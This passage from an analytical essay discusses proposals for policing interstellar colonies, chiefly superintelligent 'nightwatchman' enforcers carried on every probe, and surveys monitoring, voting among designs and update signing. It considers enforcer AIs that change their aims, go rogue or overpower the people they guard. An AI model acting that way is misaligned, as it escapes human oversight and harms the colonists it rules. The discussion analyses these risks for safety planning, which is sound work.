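The surest way to prevent new disagreements is to prevent new ideas, but this could make an AI less safe. If it banned research in fundamental physics, its colonies might never find out whether one of them could trigger vacuum decay by accident. *Far Coordination* adds that if a society's leaders could not change but its citizens could, the citizens would eventually find their government archaic or even dystopian, so they might have to be kept from changing too.

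A frozen goal also preserves any mistake in it. Suppose the founders limited each star to ten billion people because they wrongly thought food would always be scarce. A colony that had only the rule would keep enforcing it indefinitely, even when food was plentiful. If the founders had also stored their reasons, a judge could see that the limit no longer served its purpose. But stored reasons help only with mistakes about facts, because judges would still uphold something cruel if the founders had valued it for its own sake.

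Free thought might lead the colonies to agree. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions willing to follow philosophical arguments wherever they lead might all end up behaving similarly, for example if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep very different values. But an AI couldn't count on this agreement, and it might not like the shared values.

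Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems, including the judges and workers, might deserve moral concern, and that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did them to human minds. They suggest it may be possible to design minds that these practices don't harm. They describe the methods despite these concerns, partly because unscrupulous people might use them.

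If each of 100 billion colonies started 15 judges a day and deleted them after their ruling, the colonies would delete about 550 trillion minds a year. They could instead let the judges go on living without any authority, but each colony would then have to provide for a population that grew by 15 a day.

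## Can enforcement be sent along with every expedition?

We may never find a reliable way to keep distant colonies in agreement. A more modest plan is to let them disagree about almost everything, but send an enforcer with each expedition to prevent the few acts that could harm everyone else. The enforcer would already be there when somebody broke the rules, so it wouldn't matter how long the news took to reach home.

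### Why punishment from a distance fails

Forethought illustrates the problem by imagining a contract between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy wants more hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible, and Earl wants more copies of himself. So Earl agrees to run some hedonium on Earth, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in Andromeda. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out about two million years later (a round figure, since light takes about 2.5 million). Earl can then stop, but Andy has already had two million years of hedonium for nothing. The news may take even longer to reach other people who might trade with Andy.

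Earl might never hear of it, because from space a computer running hedonium probably looks the same as one running copies of Earl.

Even if the cheating were visible, Earl's threat to stop would work only if Andy cared enough about the distant future. Suppose that Earl's side of the deal is worth b a year to Andy, that Andy's own side costs c a year, and that Andy discounts the future at a rate r, perhaps because something might end the deal in any given year. An honest Andy gets b − c every year. A cheating Andy gets the full b, but only until Earl finds out after a delay of d years. Honesty pays better only if

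d < ln(b ÷ c) ÷ r

If b is twice c and r is 1 per cent a year, the threat works at distances up to 69 light-years. For it to work in Andromeda, r would have to be below about one in 3.6 million a year. Neighbouring stars could therefore rely on trust and the threat of retaliation in their dealings with each other, but this probably wouldn't work between galaxies.

Force would also arrive too late, and the neighbours of a conquered galaxy would each prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the war to others. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together despite communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. The delay to the nearest star is 17 times longer. A defensive advantage would protect peaceful colonies from conquest, but it would also protect colonies whose rulers tortured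 their inhabitants.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Robert Nozick called a government that protects people from violence and theft, enforces contracts and does little else a "night-watchman state". In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) gave the same job to a superintelligent AI on Earth. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences while humanity decided what to do next. It would also block early claims to space. Neyman compares such claims to a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in return for parts of Canada. Neyman later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

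A few weeks earlier, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had suggested something similar for space, in a one-sentence comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He expected people to find a way to enforce laws, such as having AI monitors travel with the settlers and stop them doing forbidden things. In August 2025, Aviel Parrack added a longer sketch to the same discussion. In it, "servant angels" guard the physical world with overwhelming force but have very few privileges, while most people live in virtual worlds with almost unlimited freedom.

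AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a successor to AI 2027, linked the name "nightwatchman" to interstellar probes. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it as a positive vision of how humanity should proceed, whereas AI 2027 was a forecast. The AI 2040 supplement on space mentions in passing that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a nightwatchman to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought developed this remark into a full proposal in August 2026.

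### How the nightwatchman would work

The scheme has five main parts:

1. Every probe leaving the Solar System carries a superintelligent nightwatchman. People would first have to agree on its design and its rules, which might delay settlement.
2. At the destination, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else. It monitors the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
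3. It lets no probe leave the new system without a copy of itself, and it blocks launches that break rules against wasteful racing.
4. It enforces a short universal code, which requires colonists to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they govern themselves as they like.
5. It accepts updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or after somebody discovers a new way of destroying the universe.

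The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts for anyone who asked. The one in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make sure they were running copies of Earl, so Earl would no longer need to make threats. It might collect taxes too, to pay for things like scientific research or defence against aliens.

The third rule lets the scheme spread without help from home. If all the first probes carry a nightwatchman, so will all their descendants. But a probe that escaped without one could found colonies that launched more probes without nightwatchmen. An early escape would be much worse than a late one, because the probe could claim a large empty region instead of finding nearly every star already guarded.

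Forethought would in principle exempt probes that are very slow or can't copy themselves. The nightwatchmen have to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or start a galaxy-wide disaster, and nobody yet knows how advanced such a probe would be. Sending them afterwards would be unwise because the colonists might outrun or overpower them. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone is less worried about the first missions. He argues that a ship launched in the next few decades would be slow enough for a later one to catch, and that its settlers would probably accept an invitation to join a common system of government, though he doesn't much like the idea.

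The second rule may be the hardest to satisfy. A nightwatchman that never changed would be easier to keep loyal, but the colony around it would keep inventing things and might eventually overpower it. For this reason, Neyman wants the version on Earth to keep improving itself, but its goals might not survive the changes. Forethought suggests waiting to settle other stars until technology is close to its limits. The colonists would then have little left to invent, so the nightwatchman would have little need to change.

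Enforcement would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. The proposal requires "100% reliability", by which Forethought means an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. With 100 billion colonies and a one-in-a-billion risk per century in each, there would again be about 100 attempts per century to start a galaxy-wide disaster. If the nightwatchmen missed one attempt in 10,000, the risk would be about 1 per cent a century. To keep it at 1 per cent over ten billion years, they could miss only one in a trillion. Even that assumes that attempts happen at random, whereas a clever attacker would look for the weakest nightwatchman and wait for the best moment.

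### Stone's alternatives

Stone (2026), in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, looks for ways to prevent galaxy-wide disasters more generally. He argues that they become inevitable when space contains many actors that are powerful enough to cause one and free to act independently, so a civilisation must change at least one of those conditions. Four of his options involve some kind of oversight.

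| Option | What stops a dangerous colony | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on resources, with a strong enforcer | One enforcer that alone may own enough to defeat any colony | The enforcer could become corrupt, change its values or start a disaster itself |
| A limit on resources, upheld by norms | Other colonies that join forces against anyone who exceeds it | A few colonies could reject the limit and pool their resources |
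| Oversight built into infrastructure | Monitors that look for specific dangers and raise the alarm | Help may arrive too late |
| A central source of updates | AIs at every star that follow the same guidance | The centre is a single point of failure |

The limit on resources would be the smallest amount that lets a civilisation start a disaster. This might prevent vacuum decay if triggering it takes the energy of many stars, but it would not prevent dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating weapons. Colonies could also get round the limit by combining. For example, if a disaster took the energy of ten stars, any ten colonies with one star each could cause it. The enforcer would therefore have to supervise alliances and communications as well as property, which Stone considers in deep tension with free will. If the enforcer concentrated its forces, they would arrive late,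 but if it spread them out, a colony might defeat the local detachment.

Norms don't require giving one enforcer so much power, but they depend on neighbours noticing a violation in time and being willing to fight. Stone expects that, among billions of colonies with different values, some will break the limit together quite often.

Oversight built into infrastructure is the gentlest option. In the comments on Stone's 2025 post, Jacob Watts proposed a network of monitors with little power. They would watch for a few specific dangers, immediately delete everything else they saw, and alert others when they found something. Stone thinks this could expose a dangerous project long before anyone had built the necessary equipment. But when Watts first suggested it, Stone asked whether a response could arrive before the disaster. Even at Proxima's distance, a fleet would need 47 years, so the alarm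 would be useful only if the project took longer than that. Watts replied that enforcement might then have to be both powerful and local, which is true of the nightwatchman.

Another way is to take away people's power to cause a disaster, so that nobody has to police them. Toby Ord suggested that people could live in virtual worlds run by machines, where they couldn't affect anything outside. The machines could still endanger the galaxy, so they would have to be as trustworthy as a nightwatchman.

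Stone doesn't choose a favourite. He thinks any plan people make now is extremely likely to be bad, and that a superintelligence would replace it if humanity solved the alignment problem.

### Mistakes in the code

A bad code could last for billions of years, because the nightwatchmen would be strong enough to defeat anyone who tried to change it by force. Forethought accepts that the scheme is a form of lock-in. A code that forbids too much and is hard to revise may prevent moral and social progress, but somebody will find a way round one that forbids too little or is easy to revise. Forethought proposes keeping the code short and settling the final version only after careful reflection. It also argues that the scheme would lock in far less than the obvious alternatives, such as filling the universe with hedonium or having one wise AI make every important decision at each star.

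Even a short set of rules may need a lot of interpretation. To enforce the ban on astronomical suffering, a nightwatchman must decide which computer programs can suffer. It will allow enormous cruelty if it wrongly decides that none can, and forbid a great deal that harms nobody if it wrongly decides that nearly all can. The AI 2040 supplement acknowledges that even a superintelligence might have to think hard about where to draw such lines.

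Property rights are easier to define, but a nightwatchman that enforced them would make whatever division of the stars came first almost impossible to undo. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that AI 2040 would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent ownership of cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies.

Neyman hoped that a narrow peacekeeper could leave such questions for later. A commenter doubted this, because once war is impossible, much depends on what happens if negotiations fail. On Earth, everyone could keep what they already owned, but nobody owns the stars yet, so the peacekeeper's rules might have to allocate them before anyone has agreed on who gets them.

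### One design or many?

If every nightwatchman had the same fault, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. Using different designs would make a shared fault less likely, but as Forethought points out, each extra design adds another chance of a fault that lets one system go rogue and destroy the rest.

A third arrangement would put several designs at every star and have them act only when most agree. Neyman suggests something similar for Earth, with separate systems that check one another like the branches of the American government. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious fault.

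| Arrangement | Chance that the fault affects every star | Chance that it affects at least one star |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the stars | practically 0 | 9.6% |
| The same three designs at every star, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

So variety is much more useful within a star system than between systems. As with the copies of a probe's files, voting doesn't help against a shared fault, such as a mistake in the code. Three superintelligences at the same star might also find they had more in common with one another than with the people they were guarding.

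### How much would it have to watch?

A nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or weaken its control. Forethought thinks this might mean monitoring every large industrial facility in a star system, but hopes it wouldn't require surveillance of individuals. Monitoring could vary with the danger. Missing a few people who avoided their taxes would do little harm, but monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect. Watts thought nobody would need to read the diaries of farmers on a world without advanced technology, but the head of a research company with dangerous equipment should expect much closer attention.

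This seems reasonable for launches and large weapons, which need big machines. It is much less reassuring as a way to prevent suffering, because a computer that runs tormented minds may look like any other from outside. To enforce rules against it, a nightwatchman would have to know what every sufficiently large computer was doing. In a society where most people live as software, that comes close to reading everyone's thoughts.

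An AI inspector has an advantage over a human one because its owners can erase its memory. In the discussion of Neyman's proposal, one participant suggested that such an inspector could search anywhere for self-replicating weapons, report only what it found about them and forget the rest. Another answered that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to search for only one thing, and that once the searches exist, it is tempting to use them for other purposes. Erasing the inspector's memory helps only if colonists can confirm the erasure. Forethought grants that some people would consider a future under such surveillance less valuable, however well it worked.

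### Updates that arrive at different times

An enemy who could forge an update could change the law at every star. Digital signatures would make forgery difficult, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. But thieves might steal the key, or the government that holds it might come to abuse it, and the nightwatchmen would enforce any update signed with it. Requiring signatures from authorities at several stars would make this less likely but would slow every change.

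Genuine updates can also conflict. Suppose two regional assemblies 1,000 light-years apart have equal authority, and one forbids an experiment just as the other permits it. For up to 1,000 years, nightwatchmen near the first will stop the experiment while those near the second allow it. If assemblies could only add prohibitions, nightwatchmen could apply the updates in any order and eventually have the same code, but the code could never become less strict. If assemblies could also repeal prohibitions, nightwatchmen would have to apply the updates in an agreed order, and a nightwatchman can't be sure of that order until it has waited long enough for every earlier update to arrive.

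If the centre of the galaxy put a new prohibition to a vote of all its colonies, the proposal would take about 50,000 years to reach the edge. The votes would take as long to come back, and the result as long again to go out, for a total of about 150,000 years. The result would take even longer to reach some probes in flight. An update sent ten years after a probe left at 90 per cent of light speed would catch up only when the probe was 90 light-years away.

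An urgent warning could take effect on arrival, but a description of a new way to destroy the universe is also a set of instructions for doing it. The sender would have to encrypt the warning so that only nightwatchmen could read it. Even then, a colony might make the same discovery before it arrived.

Forethought doesn't expect such warnings to be needed, because scientists would probably have discovered all physically possible disasters before anyone left the Solar System. It also notes that the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from the centre. If the physics is complete, a nightwatchman could manage without updates about it. But moral questions may stay open much longer, and a nightwatchman that accepted no updates would keep its makers' answers to them.

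### A guarantee nobody can give yet

No colony could ever resist the nightwatchmen, so whoever builds the first ones would need extremely good evidence that they would enforce the code and do nothing else. Forethought says nobody should trust any present government with this much power, since tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely defined job eventually. Without such guarantees, it says, "we would probably oppose it".

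Several readers of Neyman's proposal doubted that such guarantees are possible. One argued that training tends to give a model many values besides the intended one, so a nightwatchman would have political opinions and couldn't be a neutral judge. Another thought that controlling an intelligent system might always be at least as hard as stopping teenagers from drinking, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers instead of clear rules. That may be too pessimistic about a precise rule such as "no launch without a copy", which a mathematical proof might cover, but not about the ban on suffering.

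A reader who feared a permanent world dictatorship preferred to give several watchmen separate territories and let people move to the one they liked best. This might restrain a bad watchman on Earth, but moving between stars takes years or centuries, and one lax territory could still start a disaster that reached all the others.

### Switching the nightwatchmen off

Surveillance would not have to last for ever. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could turn themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small share would need to be lived under surveillance. As a rough illustration, neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact in about 130 billion years, which is 1.3 per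 cent of the ten trillion years for which the smallest stars can shine.

The nightwatchmen wouldn't need a message telling them to stop, because each could work out the date for itself. But stars within a galaxy never lose contact, so if the Milky Way's nightwatchmen switched off, any one of its 100 billion star systems could again endanger the rest, as well as those in Andromeda. The loss would be total within that group of galaxies, but it wouldn't spread further. Forethought acknowledges that switching off would also end the protection against extreme suffering.

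### Is the result a singleton?

A nightwatchman has most of the powers in Bostrom's definition. It can defeat any rival at its own star, it controls who owns what, and it may collect taxes. Together, the nightwatchmen would have these powers everywhere, although they would not share a mind and no headquarters would direct them from day to day.

The nightwatchmen most resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, but they would cope better with distance because they would detect and punish cheating on the spot. But they would guard against the colonists better than against one another. If the nightwatchman at one star changed its aims, the others would find out years or millennia later and would then have to attack a star system that was probably easy to defend.

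It is also debatable whether the scheme has a "decision-making agency". If the nightwatchmen accept no updates, all the highest-level decisions come before the first launch, and the scheme is closer to a constitution than to a government. If they do accept updates, somebody is still making decisions, but changing a law may take 150,000 years. Since Bostrom sets no time limit, either version could qualify under his broad definition.

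A single AI could use the same scheme on its own colonies. It could let their workers learn, redesign themselves and even change their goals, while a nightwatchman at each star controlled launches and dangerous experiments. The AI would then control a few kinds of action without needing its colonies to share its goals. This would suit an AI that mainly wanted to be safe from its own parts. It would be much less useful to one that wanted every star to serve a particular purpose, because a short list of prohibitions can prevent harm without making a colony do anything useful.
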